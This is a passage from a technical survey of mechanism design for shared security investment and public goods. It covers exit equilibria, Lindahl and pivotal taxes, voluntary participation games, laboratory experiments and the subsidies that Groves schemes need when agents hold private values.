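With a = 0.5 and c = 0.05, this holds for groups of up to six. In a group of seven or more, the remaining members gain so much collectively from investing that they would keep doing so even if the leaver invested. The only exit equilibrium is then the one in which the leaver free-rides, and every efficient scheme needs outside money.

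### Which equilibrium to expect

A designer cannot assume the favourable outcome. Naghizadeh and Liu give the conditions under which each equilibrium exists but no rule for choosing between them. Tracing the agents' adjustments step by step with the numbers above gives some idea of where a departure would lead.

Suppose the scheme is running, each agent invests 1.565, and one leaves. The other two still provide 3.130 units of protection, which is more than the leaver would want to buy, so it stops investing. The other two then each raise their investment to 2.267, which gives the leaver even less reason to start again. The adjustment ends in the equilibrium that is worst for the scheme. It also ends there if the agents start from the unregulated equilibrium with equal investments and two begin to cooperate without the third.

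The middle equilibrium, in which both sides invest, is unlikely to last. If the leaver cuts its investment slightly, the others raise theirs, and the leaver then makes a larger cut. With these numbers, each round multiplies the disturbance by 2.7, until one side stops investing.

The others would stop investing if the agent that leaves had been the only investor before the scheme began. In the unregulated game, one agent can invest 4.605 while the other two invest nothing. If that agent refuses to join, the others can continue to invest nothing. But only one agent at a time can be the sole investor, and either of the other two could leave and free-ride. The caps are then +0.232 for the former sole investor and −0.088 for each of the others, for a total of +0.057. An efficient scheme without outside money is still possible, but the other two would not join if taxes were zero. The former sole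 investor has to pay them to join, out of what it saves by no longer investing alone.

Members might also stop on purpose, to deter others from leaving. Naghizadeh and Liu expect that in repeated play, a group could keep its members by playing the equilibrium that is worse for the leaver after each departure. In a single round, the leaver could doubt this threat, as it could in the star.

### Investors and the agents that rely on them

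Groups often contain both agents that can protect themselves well and agents that cannot. Naghizadeh and Liu simulated a group of ten agents. Eight were self-dependent, with a weight a_1 that varied from 1 to 10, and two were reliant, with a weight a_2 below 1 (0.1 in one simulation and 0.9 in the other). Investment cost 0.05 per unit.

The reliant agents invest nothing at the optimum in either simulation, so a_2 has no effect on anyone's cost inside the scheme or on the Lindahl taxes. It matters only if a reliant agent leaves. With a_2 = 0.1, there is an exit equilibrium in which the agent that leaves must provide its own security and the other nine stop investing. With a_2 = 0.9, no such equilibrium exists, and a reliant agent that leaves continues to free-ride.

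With a_2 = 0.1, the pivotal mechanism ran a surplus and the reliant agents were willing to join the Lindahl scheme. With a_2 = 0.9, the pivotal mechanism ran a deficit and the reliant agents stayed out of the Lindahl scheme.

Working through the case a_1 = 2 shows how large the difference is:

| Reliant agent | a_2 = 0.1, others stop | a_2 = 0.9, others carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the Lindahl scheme, including tax | 0.043 | 0.043 |
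| Cost after leaving | 0.847 | 0.008 |
| Pivotal tax | 0.276 | 0.0005 |

If an agent with a_2 = 0.1 has to protect itself, it buys 6.93 units and still faces a 50% risk, so it would pay up to 0.839 to be in the scheme. Each of the eight investors has to be paid to stay, because it could leave and ride free on the other seven, but 0.026 each is enough. The two reliant agents would pay more than enough to cover the total of 0.211. With a_2 = 0.9, they would pay only 0.002 between them, so no scheme can balance.

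Even when enough money is available to keep investors in the scheme, the Lindahl scheme may not collect it. With a_1 = 2 and a_2 = 0.1, it taxes each reliant agent 0.036, which gives each investor a subsidy of only 0.009, so the investors leave. They gain less by leaving when a_1 is higher. When a_1 is above about 3.8, an investor that leaves has to keep investing, and by a_1 = 5 its cost would be 0.016 outside the scheme and 0.013 inside, so it stays. In this region the Lindahl scheme also achieves efficiency, participation and balance together.

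So reliant agents will fund the investors if they are bad at protecting themselves and expect to have to do so after leaving. The second condition is doubtful because, even with a_2 = 0.1, there is another exit equilibrium in which the investors keep investing and the leaver pays nothing. A reliant agent that quits a running scheme would end up in that equilibrium. The surplus in the first simulation depends on choosing the one in which the leaver has to protect itself.

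### One agent whose investment counts most

In Naghizadeh and Liu's third variation, each unit agent 1 invests protects everyone, including agent 1, with weight a > 1. Everyone else's investment has weight 1. As in the star, only the dominant agent invests at the optimum, but here the other agents can also protect each other.

If an ordinary agent leaves, the dominant agent goes on investing for the rest. If the dominant agent leaves, the outcome depends on whether a is above N − 1. The remaining N − 1 agents invest for their joint benefit, so together they value each unit N − 1 times as much as one agent would. If a is below N − 1, this outweighs the dominant agent's greater effectiveness, so they do all the investing and the dominant agent rides free. If a is above N − 1, the dominant agent buys more protection for itself than they would buy as a group, so they ride free.

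Naghizadeh and Liu simulated ten agents with c = 0.45, so that the change comes at a = 9. Their formulas give these figures on either side of it:

| | a just below 9 | a just above 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant agent's cost after leaving | 0.050 | 0.200 |
| Dominant agent's cost in the Lindahl scheme | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Pivotal payment to the dominant agent | 1.753 | 0.405 |
| Smallest outside subsidy that keeps everyone in | 0.215 | 0.065 |

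A dominant agent that leaves the scheme faces a risk of 0.05 on both sides of the threshold. Above the threshold, however, it has to buy that protection itself, at a cost of 0.150, so it gains far more from staying than it does below. The gain from the optimum is about 0.335 on both sides, so this is another exception to the rule that schemes improve only as they become less useful.

The improvement is still not enough. An ordinary agent can free-ride on the dominant agent whether it joins or not, so it will pay at most c/(aN(N − 1)), or 0.0006 when a = 9. Its Lindahl tax is 0.026, so it leaves. Its pivotal tax is about 0.0003, and nine such taxes cover almost none of a payment of 0.405. (Naghizadeh and Liu's appendix shows the ordinary agents receiving money because of an algebra error, but the mechanism runs a deficit either way.) Changing the scheme would not help, because the agents'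 maximum payments sum to (c/a)(1 − ln N) above the threshold, which is the star's formula divided by a, and to even less below it.

In all three variations, an agent is easier to keep in the scheme if leaving would force it to stop free riding and invest, or to keep investing without help. This must be true of every agent whose money the scheme needs. The dominant agent is cheaper to retain if it would have to protect itself after leaving, but that doesn't make the ordinary agents willing to pay.

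### When agents misjudge the risk

So far the agents have judged their risks correctly. Abdallah, Woods and colleagues (2022), in *TASHAROK*, studied agents that do not. They call these agents defenders, and each looks after part of a network through which an attacker moves step by step towards valuable assets. The defenders perceive a true probability p as

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α)

A defender with α = 1 sees probabilities as they are. A defender with a lower α exaggerates small probabilities and understates large ones. With α = 0.5, the defender sees a 1% chance as 12% and a 90% chance as 72%.

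This bias can make a defender spend its money in the wrong place. Suppose an attacker must pass through a line of K defenders' assets, and each defender has a budget of B/K to spend on the links between them and on the link into the first asset. The regulator would spend everything on the first link, which protects everybody. The second defender's true risk is the same whether it strengthens the first link or the second. But a biased defender believes that two moderately strong links are safer than one strong link and one weak one, so it spends its whole budget on the second link, which does not protect the first defender. In equilibrium, every defender spends its budget on the link into its own asset.

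With losses L_i, the highest tax that defender i would accept is then

L_i [exp(−iB/K) − exp(−B)]

For four defenders with a total budget of 8 and losses of 100 each, the caps are 13.50, 1.80, 0.21 and zero. The last defender pays nothing because the whole budget already lies between it and the attacker.

These caps come from comparing joining with the unregulated equilibrium, and they would be lower if the comparison were with an exit equilibrium. If only the second defender stayed out, the other three could still put their budgets on the first link, and the second defender could add its own budget anywhere on its path. Its true risk would be exp(−B), the same as if it had joined, so it would not be willing to pay anything to join.

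Abdallah and colleagues also state a theorem that biased defenders pay higher Lindahl taxes because they see a larger benefit in other defenders' investments. They assume that an attack on any link succeeds with probability at most 1/e, or 37%, and that the other defenders' investments stay fixed. Their weighting formula supports the theorem only when this probability is small. On a single link with a 1% chance of a successful attack, a defender with α = 0.5 sees the marginal benefit of investment as 0.027 when it is really 0.010. At 37%, it sees the benefit as 0.18 when it is really 0.37, so its tax would be lower. The perceived and true benefits are equal for this defender at about 5%, so the theorem holds only under a stricter condition than the one they give.

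They then simulated four systems with two defenders each: part of an electricity grid, an industrial control system, an online shop and an internet telephone network. With α = 0.4, total losses at the unregulated equilibrium were 3 times those at the optimum in the grid, 180 times in the control system, 450 times in the shop and 390 times in the telephone network. More biased defenders would accept higher taxes to join, because their true losses outside the scheme were much greater.

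Most of this gain comes from correcting the bias rather than the externality. With unbiased defenders, the optimum reduces the shop's total loss only from 47.0 to 45.0 and doesn't reduce the grid's. Good advice on where to spend the budget might achieve much of the gain from correcting the bias without any taxes. The defenders' willingness to pay is also doubtful, because the simulations measure it by true losses. A defender that misjudges its risks would pay that much for someone else to direct its spending only if it knew its judgement was poor.

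Unlike in the standard Lindahl scheme, the taxes in these simulations don't balance. Each defender's security budget is fixed, and taxes come from a separate pool of money. Abdallah and colleagues give an example in which their version of the Lindahl scheme runs a deficit. In the control system, their version collects money from both defenders, while the pivotal mechanism pays both.

### Judging an exit among neighbours

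An agent in a large network may know only the agents it deals with directly, which is not enough to work out the exit equilibrium. *Incentive mechanism design for security investment with local exit equilibrium* (Hu, Zhu and Zhao, 2019) therefore uses a local version, in which an exit affects only the neighbours of the agent that leaves. It combines this version with a modified Lindahl scheme, called the quantized externality mechanism, and simulates agents playing public-goods games on complex networks. In the simulations, the mechanism raised security investment, and the share of agents taking part stabilised.

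A local calculation is simpler, but it does not necessarily make an agent more willing to join. A leaf in the star has only the root as a neighbour, so it expects to lose the same 0.0011 by leaving under either calculation. The local calculation could change the decision in a network where much of an agent's protection comes through longer chains, because the agent would overlook some of the effects of its departure.

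## How many agents join when joining is a choice

A scheme that fails the exit-equilibrium test cannot keep every agent, but it may keep some. Economists work out how many by modeling joining as a move that agents make in a game before the scheme begins.

### A game in two stages

Tatsuyoshi Saijo and Takehiko Yamato set out the standard two-stage model in 1999. In the first stage, all agents decide at the same time whether to join. In the second, the members learn who has joined and run the scheme among themselves. Outsiders pay nothing and enjoy whatever the members produce. The model allows any scheme that is efficient for its members and treats identical members alike.

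Wakayama and Yamato (2019), in *Comparison of the voluntary contribution and Pareto-efficient mechanisms under voluntary participation*, work through an example with identical agents. Each has 10 units of money, and the public good costs one unit of money per unit. An agent that keeps x units of money and enjoys y units of the good has a payoff of x^0.7 y^0.3, so here a higher number is better. In an efficient scheme each member spends 3 and keeps 7, whatever the size of the group. The same formula gives the rows for larger groups:

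| Members | Amount of the good | Each member's payoff | Each outsider's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 5.43 | 6.97 |
| 2 | 6 | 6.68 | 8.58 |
| 3 | 9 | 7.55 | 9.69 |
| 9 | 27 | 10.49 | 13.47 |
| 10 | 30 | 10.83 | – |

Suppose there are two agents. If both join, each gets 6.68, but either could get 6.97 by staying out. If neither joins, there is no public good and both get zero, so one of them will join. In equilibrium there is exactly one member. The same is true with three agents or with ten, because an outsider that joined a lone member would lower its own payoff from 6.97 to 6.68. The equilibrium amount of the good is therefore always 3 units, while the efficient amount is 6 for two agents, 9 for three and 30 for ten. With ten agents, everyone could have had 10.83, but nine of them get 6.97 and the lone member gets 5.43.

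More agents join if they care more about the good. Write α for the exponent on money, which is 0.7 in the example. A member of a group of T agents stays in if

ln(T/(T − 1)) ≥ α ln α/(α − 1)

Saijo and Yamato (2009), in *Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation*, calculate the value of α at which the two sides are equal. It is 0.5 for a group of two, 0.202 for three and 0.029 for ten. Each member of an efficient scheme spends 1 − α of its money on the good. Everyone in a group of two therefore joins only if that share is at least 50%. The minimum rises to about 80% for a group of three and about 97% for a group of ten, and few public goods are worth that much of a member's budget.

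These equilibria do not determine which agent will be the lone member, and identical agents have no obvious way to decide. Wakayama and Yamato therefore study the equilibrium in which every agent joins with the same probability. In the example, this probability is 95% with two agents, 67% with three, 19% with ten and 1.9% with a hundred. The expected number of members is about two in every case. With ten agents, the expected amount of the good is 5.8 units out of a possible 30, and there is a 12% chance that nobody joins.

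Agents are more likely to join a less ambitious scheme. Wakayama and Yamato compare the efficient scheme with one in which each member simply chooses its own contribution. With ten agents, the probability of joining rises from 19% to 24%, but members give less, so the expected amount of the good is 43% lower and the expected payoff is 7% lower. In their calculations, the less ambitious scheme gives higher payoffs only when agents care a great deal about the good, for example when α is 0.1 and there are at least six agents.

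### Outsiders who can still contribute

In Saijo and Yamato's game an outsider contributes nothing, whereas an agent that leaves a security scheme can go on investing. With two agents, letting the outsider contribute reverses the result. If agent 1 stays out, agent 2 alone would buy 3 units, and agent 1 would want to add a little. Agent 2 would then cut back, and they would end up contributing 1.76 each, with a payoff of 6.39 each. Each would get 6.68 if both joined, so both join. An agent gains by staying out of Saijo and Yamato's game because it is then committed to giving nothing, and the other agent has to buy all of the good.

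With three agents, letting an outsider contribute is not enough to make all three join. If one leaves, the other two still buy 6 units, and the outsider does not want to add more. It gets 8.58, compared with 7.55 as a member.

In the ten-agent star, outsiders can invest. If member leaves pay equal taxes, the joining game ends with an agreement between the root and one leaf, the same agreement that cut the total cost to 0.800. A second leaf would gain extra protection worth 0.017 by joining, but it would have to pay 0.022, its half of the payment that keeps the root in. The other eight leaves therefore stay out.

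### The impossibility theorems

Saijo and Yamato also prove results for agents who differ. They test for voluntary participation, where agents who stay out contribute nothing. If the remaining members could settle on more than one amount of the good, an agent who stays out expects the lowest.

When agent i's payoff is x_i + β_i ln y, where β_i measures how much it cares about the good, it pays exactly β_i under Lindahl prices. Saijo and Yamato prove that voluntary participation then fails for any group of two or more agents and any values of β_i, as long as every agent can afford its payment. The agent with the smallest β is better off staying out when all the others join. Joining would multiply the amount of the good by at most n/(n − 1), where n is the number of agents. That increase is worth at most β ln(n/(n − 1)) to the agent, which is less than 0.7β, while joining costs it β.

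An agent still wants to join if it cares far more than the rest, with a β at least 1.72 times the sum of everyone else's. At most one agent can meet this condition. If the group contains two or more copies of every agent, no agent wants to join.

Different taxes would not solve the problem. With ten identical agents, each would pay at most 0.105β to join an efficient scheme rather than stay out. Together they would pay at most 1.05β towards a good that costs 10β, so almost nine-tenths of the money would have to come from elsewhere.

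Two further theorems do not require the scheme to be efficient. One covers any two-agent scheme that has an equilibrium, produces exactly what its members pay for, and lets a lone member choose what is best for itself. No such scheme satisfies voluntary participation if the agents have payoffs like those in the example, with α above 0.5, and would each spend the same amount on the good if alone. In the example, each agent can get 6.97 by staying out while the other joins, and no use of their combined 20 units of money gives both of them that much.

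The other theorem applies to larger groups. It mainly requires that the existing members do not pay more in total when one more agent joins. Voluntary participation then fails if some agent values another unit of the good, beyond what the others would provide, at no more than its cost. Because the others do not pay more in total when this agent joins, the amount of the good rises by at most what the agent's own payment buys, and the agent values that increase at no more than the payment.

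These results depend on the agent expecting everyone else to stay in. *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms* (Saijo and Yamato, 2008) relaxes this assumption for identical agents with the logarithmic payoffs above. An agent joins a Lindahl scheme only if it expects that, without it, fewer than 1/e of the agents (about 37%) would be in the scheme. It would have to expect at least six of the other nine agents to stay out in a group of ten, and at least 63 of the other 99 in a group of a hundred. Individual rationality is the extreme case, in which an agent expects everyone else to stay out if it does.

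### Projects that go ahead or do not

In the examples so far, the good can be provided in any amount, so one refusal reduces it a little. Other projects are all or nothing, and one refusal may cancel the whole project. Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal studied such projects in 1984. Nishimura and Shinohara (2007) point out in *A Voluntary Participation Game through a Unit-by-Unit Cost Share Mechanism* that the joining game for these projects has efficient equilibria.

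Suppose three firms each value a shared monitoring service at 6 and the service costs 10. No firm would buy it alone, but two would buy it together. In equilibrium, two firms join and pay 5 each. If either withdrew, the other would not buy the service, so a member that leaves gives up a gain of 1. The third firm pays nothing and gains 6. The outcome is efficient because the firms get the service whenever it is worth having, even though one of them does not join.

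Getting all three firms to join is harder. Each would pay 3.33, but any one of them could leave and expect the other two to buy the service anyway. The two could threaten not to buy it, but they would each lose 1 by carrying out the threat. Nobody joining is also an equilibrium, since one firm gains nothing by joining alone.

Participation is therefore efficient only if each member is needed. For a good that comes in many units, Nishimura and Shinohara achieve this by having agents decide separately about each unit. In their example, there are two agents and each unit costs 1. The first unit is worth 1.50 to each agent, and each later unit is worth 0.15 less than the one before. One agent alone would buy 4 units, and the efficient amount is 7.

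If each agent decides once whether to join and members split the cost equally, each gets 3.85 when both join. Either could get 5.10 by staying out while the other buys 4 units. So only one joins, and together they gain 6.20 instead of the 7.70 they would gain if both joined.

If the agents decide on each unit separately, we can work backwards from the seventh. It is worth 0.60 to each agent, so neither would buy it alone, but both will join and pay 0.50 each. The sixth is worth 0.75 to each agent, plus the gain of 0.10 from going on to the seventh. That is still less than the cost of 1, so again both must join, and both do. The fifth is worth 0.90, or 1.25 once the agents count their gains from the last two units, so one agent will buy it alone. The same holds for each of the first four. The agents end up with all 7 units, and both have to join only for the last two.

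This result depends on the agents' expectations. If each expects the other to stay out after the fourth unit, the process stops there, which is also an equilibrium. Nishimura and Shinohara rule it out by assuming that a group of agents will abandon a plan if they can all gain by switching to another. They also assume that no agent's later decisions depend on who paid earlier, but an agent that paid for the first five units might well hold back if the other has paid for none.

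One real case is the Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer. Countries signed it in 1987 and tightened it at conferences in 1990, 1992, 1995 and 1997, so they could decide on each round of cuts separately.

### Who attends the meeting

The Coase theorem holds that if bargaining is costless and everyone's rights are clear, the people affected by an externality will reach an efficient outcome. In 2000, Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson objected that people must first decide whether to take part in the bargaining. They made the same objection to the design of payment schemes, writing that designers "skip what we called the vital first stage of voluntary participation" (quoted in Nishimura and Shinohara).

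Dixit and Olson's model has the same two stages as Saijo and Yamato's, but the good is a yes-or-no project, and the agents who attend bargain to the outcome that is best for them as a group. The model therefore assumes that bargaining works as Coase argued, once agents have chosen to attend. Saijo and Yamato report Dixit and Olson's finding that the game has an efficient equilibrium but that even very small transaction costs can upset it.

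In the monitoring service example, suppose the three firms cannot agree beforehand on which two will attend, so each attends with the same probability. In equilibrium that probability is 37.5%, and at least two attend only 32% of the time. With ten such firms, the service is worth 60 to them and still costs 10, but each attends with a probability of only 6%, and they buy the service 13% of the time. Each firm has less reason to attend when more others might attend in its place.

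Now suppose that attending costs something. If all three firms attend with the same probability, each can expect to gain at most 0.19 from attending, so a cost of 0.20, which is 2% of the price of the service, is enough to keep them all away. But if the firms can settle on which two will attend, those two will do so at any cost below 1. Attendance is fragile in this example because it is hard to decide who will attend, and a group with an obvious leader or a fixed rota would avoid this problem.

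Dixit and Olson used simulations to show that attendance falls as the group grows. According to Wakayama and Yamato, Hong and Lim later supported this finding with a proof and an experiment.

### When outsiders cannot produce the good

Saijo and Yamato acknowledge that their results could change if agents lacked the means to produce the good. If only the designer can produce it, and will produce none unless everybody joins, then a scheme need only satisfy individual rationality. They add that the designer must be able to stop every agent from producing the good.

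*Wireless Power Transfer with Information Asymmetry* studies a system in which any device in range can collect the transmitter's power but none has another source. Each device first sends a one-bit message saying whether it will take part. If all agree, they run a simplified version of the Lindahl message game. If any device refuses, the transmitter sends no power.

No user can then gain by refusing to join, because the Lindahl game leaves nobody worse off than if nothing were produced. The impossibility theorems do not apply to this design because it breaks two of their conditions. Users who agreed to join are not allowed to buy power for themselves after someone refuses, and the others' payments rise from zero when the last user joins.

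The transmitter needs the number of users to detect a missing reply. The design also depends on every user acting rationally, since one careless refusal cuts off the power for everyone. A user who expects somebody else to refuse has no reason to agree, because its own answer would not change the outcome. The paper suggests a small bonus for those who agree.

The transmitter must also carry out its threat. If nine of ten users agree, serving the nine who pay would usually leave all ten better off than carrying out the threat, so the rule works only if the operator has no discretion. A threat from a machine that follows a fixed protocol may be more credible than one from a group of firms.

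### What people do in experiments

Timothy Cason and colleagues, including Saijo and Yamato, tested the joining game in experiments published in 2002 and 2004. Subjects could first announce that they would not take part, which committed them to contributing nothing. The others then chose how much to contribute, and everyone benefited from the total. *Entry or Exit?* (Nosenzo and Tufano, 2015) summarises the results as showing less free riding than the theory predicts as the rounds went on. The main reason was spite, as subjects who took part contributed less than was best for themselves in order to hurt those who had opted out.

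The two-agent example shows how spite can lead agents to participate. When one agent stays out, the other does best to contribute 3. If it contributes only 2, its own payoff falls from 5.43 to 5.28, but the outsider's falls from 6.97 to 6.17. The outsider could have had 6.39 by participating and choosing its own contribution, so it has a reason to participate next time.

These subjects punished others at their own expense without anyone having announced a threat, whereas a leaf in the star had good reason to doubt a threat to disband. Saijo and Yamato accept that their theory predicts no such cooperation and leave the conflict unresolved. Spite may be weaker among firms or governments, and in a large group a punishment would also hurt many members who had done nothing wrong.

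Nosenzo and Tufano ran a different experiment at the University of Nottingham. They put subjects in pairs and gave each 20 tokens. A token kept was worth 3 points to its owner, and a token contributed was worth 2 points to each of the pair. Two subjects who kept everything would earn 60 points each, and two who contributed everything would earn 80. Each pair played once, under one of four sets of rules:

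| Rules | Subjects | Average contribution, as a share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Both must play | 68 | 22% |
| Either can refuse beforehand, and both then get 61 points | 92 | 22% |
| Either can refuse beforehand, and both then get 70 points | 154 | 22% |
| Either can withdraw after seeing both contributions, and both then get 61 points | 68 | 47% |

The averages for the two versions with refusal beforehand cover only the pairs that went on to play.

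In Nosenzo and Tufano's experiment, 86% of subjects agreed to play when refusing paid 61 points, and half agreed when it paid 70. Selfish players who expected each other to contribute nothing would have refused in either case, since they would expect only 60 points from playing. Subjects' willingness to take risks predicted whether they joined, but their cooperativeness, measured in an earlier game, did not.

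The option to withdraw afterwards had a much larger effect. In theory, this version can sustain contributions of at most 2 tokens, but subjects contributed more than 9 on average. The share who contributed nothing fell from 43% to 25%. Subjects who had contributed more than their partner withdrew 80% of the time, which Nosenzo and Tufano interpret mainly as retaliation.

Some of these withdrawals may have been self-interested. A subject who contributed 12 tokens when the partner contributed 4 would earn 56 points by staying and 61 by withdrawing. If the partner contributed 8, the same subject would earn 64 by staying, so withdrawing would mean giving up 3 points.

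The 47% is also an average of what subjects offered before anyone withdrew. At least one subject withdrew in 76% of pairs, and those pairs produced nothing. Even if both subjects in every remaining pair had contributed all their tokens, only about 24% of all tokens would have been delivered, barely above the 22% when both had to play. Average earnings could have been at most 65.5 points, compared with 64.4 when both had to play. The threat of withdrawal made subjects offer more, but they withdrew so often that the pairs could have gained little.

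In this experiment, one refusal ended the project for both players, so it is closer to the wireless scheme than to a security game. Nosenzo and Tufano acknowledge that neither kind of opting out could apply to goods such as clean air. Although the rate of joining was 86%, at least one subject refused in 12 of the 46 pairs, which would be enough to block a scheme that requires unanimity. If ten agents each joined independently at the same rate, all ten would agree only 22% of the time.

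## Private information, and what it costs to let agents refuse

In the joining games, every agent knows what the good is worth to the others, but firms deciding whether to share the cost of a security service seldom do. Each firm's losses from an attack depend on its own data, back-ups and customers, and each has a reason to understate how much the service would save it. The payments then have to reward honest reports and also give agents with little to gain a reason to take part. Doing both can cost more than the project is worth to the group.

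### Participation charges and the deficit

Take a yes-or-no public good that costs K. Only agent i knows its own value for the good, θ_i. The others regard θ_i as a random draw from a known distribution, independent of everyone else's value. The group should buy the good if the values add up to at least K, and the surplus is then

W = θ_1 + … + θ_n − K

If the group does not buy, W is zero. This section counts benefits instead of costs, so higher payoffs are better, but t_i is still what agent i pays. The payments must now also cover K, the cost of the good, so the deficit is the part of K they do not cover.

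A Groves scheme makes honesty a dominant strategy by giving each agent the whole surplus, less an amount it cannot influence. When the group buys the good, agent i pays

t_i = h_i − (Σ_{j≠i} θ_j − K)

and when it does not, agent i pays only h_i. Le, Hämäläinen and Barilla (2026), in *The Fiscal Limits of Efficient Trade*, write the participation charge as h_i, and agent i's payoff is W − h_i.

All n agents receive W, but the project produces W only once. The designer has to find the other n − 1 copies, less what the charges bring in:

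deficit = (n − 1)W − Σ h_i

Every efficient scheme in which honesty is a dominant strategy is a Groves scheme, so the designer can choose only the charges. If the designer knew that the surplus would be r, it could charge each agent (n − 1)r/n, leaving no deficit and letting each agent keep r/n. *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities* (2026) derives this form of payment for efficient schemes that agents join willingly and that stay within their budget. Without such knowledge, the size of the charges depends on when agents can refuse.

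### Before or after an agent learns its value

Under ex ante participation, an agent decides whether to join before it knows its own value, so it will accept any charge that on average does not exceed the expected surplus.

Under interim participation, an agent decides whether to join when it knows its own value but not the others'. The charge must then be acceptable to an agent with any possible value, including the worst-off type, which gains least from the scheme. If an agent that refuses gets nothing, the worst-off type has a value of zero. Its average charge cannot exceed the surplus that the others' values would generate without it.

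Ex post participation lets an agent withdraw even after learning everyone's reports. The same limit then applies in every case, not just on average.

Suppose there are two agents, the good costs 1, and each agent's value for it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The expected surplus is 1/6. If one agent's value is zero, the other's value can never exceed the cost, so there is no surplus.

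| When agents can refuse | Highest average charge per agent | Expected deficit at that charge |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | 1/6 | −1/6 (a surplus) |
| Interim | 0 | 1/6 |
| Ex post | 0 | 1/6 |

If the agents decide whether to join before learning their values, the designer can charge each of them 1/12 and balance the budget on average. If they decide afterwards, the designer needs an outside subsidy of 1/6, equal to the project's entire expected surplus.

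A scheme outside the Groves family would not reduce this figure. If an agent's value is θ, the group buys the good with probability θ, because the other agent's value must be at least 1 − θ. An agent with a slightly higher value could copy that agent's report and enjoy the good with the same probability. To prevent this, the scheme must make an agent's payoff rise with its value at the rate θ, so an agent with value θ must receive at least θ²/2. This amount, its information rent, averages 1/6. The two agents must therefore receive a total of at least 1/3 on average from a project that yields an average of 1/6. The argument holds even if honest reporting is only the best choice on average.

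Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved the corresponding result for trade in 1983. When only the seller knows its cost and only the buyer knows its value, no scheme that both join willingly can guarantee efficient trade without a subsidy. The public-good example is the same problem. Agent 2 is like a seller whose cost is 1 − θ_2, the part of the good's cost that its own value does not cover, and agent 1 is like a buyer who should buy whenever θ_1 is larger than that. In two-person trade, the conflict disappears if everyone knows in advance that there are gains to share. If both agents' values were certain to be above 0.5, they could split the cost equally without revealing those values.

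### When an agent that refuses still benefits

An agent's payoff outside a security scheme usually depends on its own type, which makes the worst-off type harder to find. Le and colleagues discuss this problem for partners who want to dissolve a firm, where anyone who refuses keeps their share. With two equal partners and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the worst-off type is a partner who values the firm at 0.5. Partners with high values expect to gain by buying and those with low values by selling, while a partner in the middle expects to gain least.

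Similarly, suppose that in the two-agent public-good example, an agent that refuses still has a probability r of enjoying the good. An agent with value θ expects θ²/2 from joining, before any charge, and rθ from refusing. The gain from joining is smallest at θ = r, where it is −r²/2. Each agent must therefore receive at least r²/2 on average to join, which raises the expected deficit from 1/6 to 1/6 + r². With r = 0.5, the expected deficit is 0.417, two and a half times the expected surplus.

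Even ex ante participation can now fail. Before learning their values, the two agents expect r/2 each from staying out, or r together, and a total of 1/6 from the project. If r exceeds 1/6, no efficient scheme can keep both agents in without outside money. This is the exit-equilibrium test applied to expected benefits instead of known costs.

In the ten-agent star, the root's outside option can also jump, because a root whose unit cost is even slightly above the leaves' can leave all the investing to them. A designer that cannot tell such a root from one that would have to protect itself must offer both roots the more generous terms.

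### A balanced scheme that some agents refuse

In 1979 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet published a scheme whose payments sum to zero whatever the agents report. To achieve this, they gave up the requirement that honest reporting be a dominant strategy. Each agent receives the effect of its report on the others, averaged over the others' possible values, instead of the actual effect. That average depends only on the agent's own report, so the other agents can pay it without changing their own incentives.

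In the example, the agents split the cost equally when they buy. Given agent 1's report, agent 2's average gain after paying its half is θ_1(1 − θ_1)/2. Agent 2 pays this amount to agent 1, and agent 1 pays θ_2(1 − θ_2)/2 to agent 2. If the values are 0.8 and 0.6, agent 1 receives 0.08 and pays 0.12, so it contributes 0.54 in total and agent 2 contributes 0.46, which together cover the cost of 1. If the group does not buy, the agents still make the side payments, which sum to zero across the two of them.

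An agent with value θ expects a payoff of θ²/2 − 1/12. Before learning its value, it expects 1/12, so it would join. If it learns that its value is below 0.408, it expects a loss and would refuse. About 41% of agents have values this low, and the chance that both agents are willing to join is only 35%. An agent with a value of zero expects to lose 0.083, because it still has to pay for the other agent's report.

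*Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences* (Hellwig, 2021) extends the scheme to agents whose values all depend on a common shock. The scheme still balances its budget and passes the ex ante test, but it fails the interim one. The designer could get the reluctant agents to join by giving everyone 1/12. That would cost 1/6 every time, the same amount the Groves scheme needs on average.

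### Capping the worst deficit

The deficit averages 1/6 but can be much larger. With no participation charges, each agent pays the part of the cost that the other's value does not cover. If both values are 1, neither agent pays anything and the designer must pay the entire cost. A public agency with a fixed reserve may care more about this case than about the average.

Le and colleagues looked for the scheme with the smallest worst-case deficit that keeps honesty a dominant strategy and satisfies interim participation. For a buyer and a seller with uniform values and costs, they reduce the deficit from 1 to 1/4. Adapted to the public good, their scheme charges each agent the amount by which the other's value exceeds 0.5, then refunds the average of that amount, 1/8. The net charge is higher when the other agent values the good more than expected, but it averages zero, so every type is still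 willing to join.

| Values | Payments without charges | Deficit | Payments with charges | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 0.375 and 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.4 and 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.375 and 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.7 and 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.575 and 0.375 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 and 0.05 | 0 and 0 | 0 | −0.125 and 0.275 | −0.15 |
| 0.2 and 0.3 | 0 and 0 | 0 | −0.125 and −0.125 | 0.25 |

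The average deficit is still 1/6. The designer now pays more often, including in some cases where the group buys nothing, but never pays more than 1/4.

No choice of charges can keep the deficit below 1/4 for every pair of values. Each agent's charge depends only on the other's value, so the average charge would not change if the two values were always equal. The average surplus would then be 1/4 and the charges would still bring in nothing on average, so the average deficit would be 1/4. The deficit must therefore be 1/4 or more for at least one pair of values.

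In the fourth row, an agent that values the good at 0.05 pays 0.275 and gets nothing. It would withdraw if it could, so the scheme has to prevent agents from leaving once they have joined. With ex post participation, the designer essentially has to return to the scheme without charges and its worst case of 1. The cap does help against collusion. Agents who coordinate false reports may raise the average deficit, but they cannot push it above 1/4, because the cap holds for every possible pair of reports.

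If agents commit before learning their values, the designer can add 1/6 to each charge, which always leaves a surplus of at least 1/12. Le and colleagues prove that, for a public good with any number of agents, the designer can avoid a deficit in every case if the agents' expected values add up to at least the cost.

### Large groups

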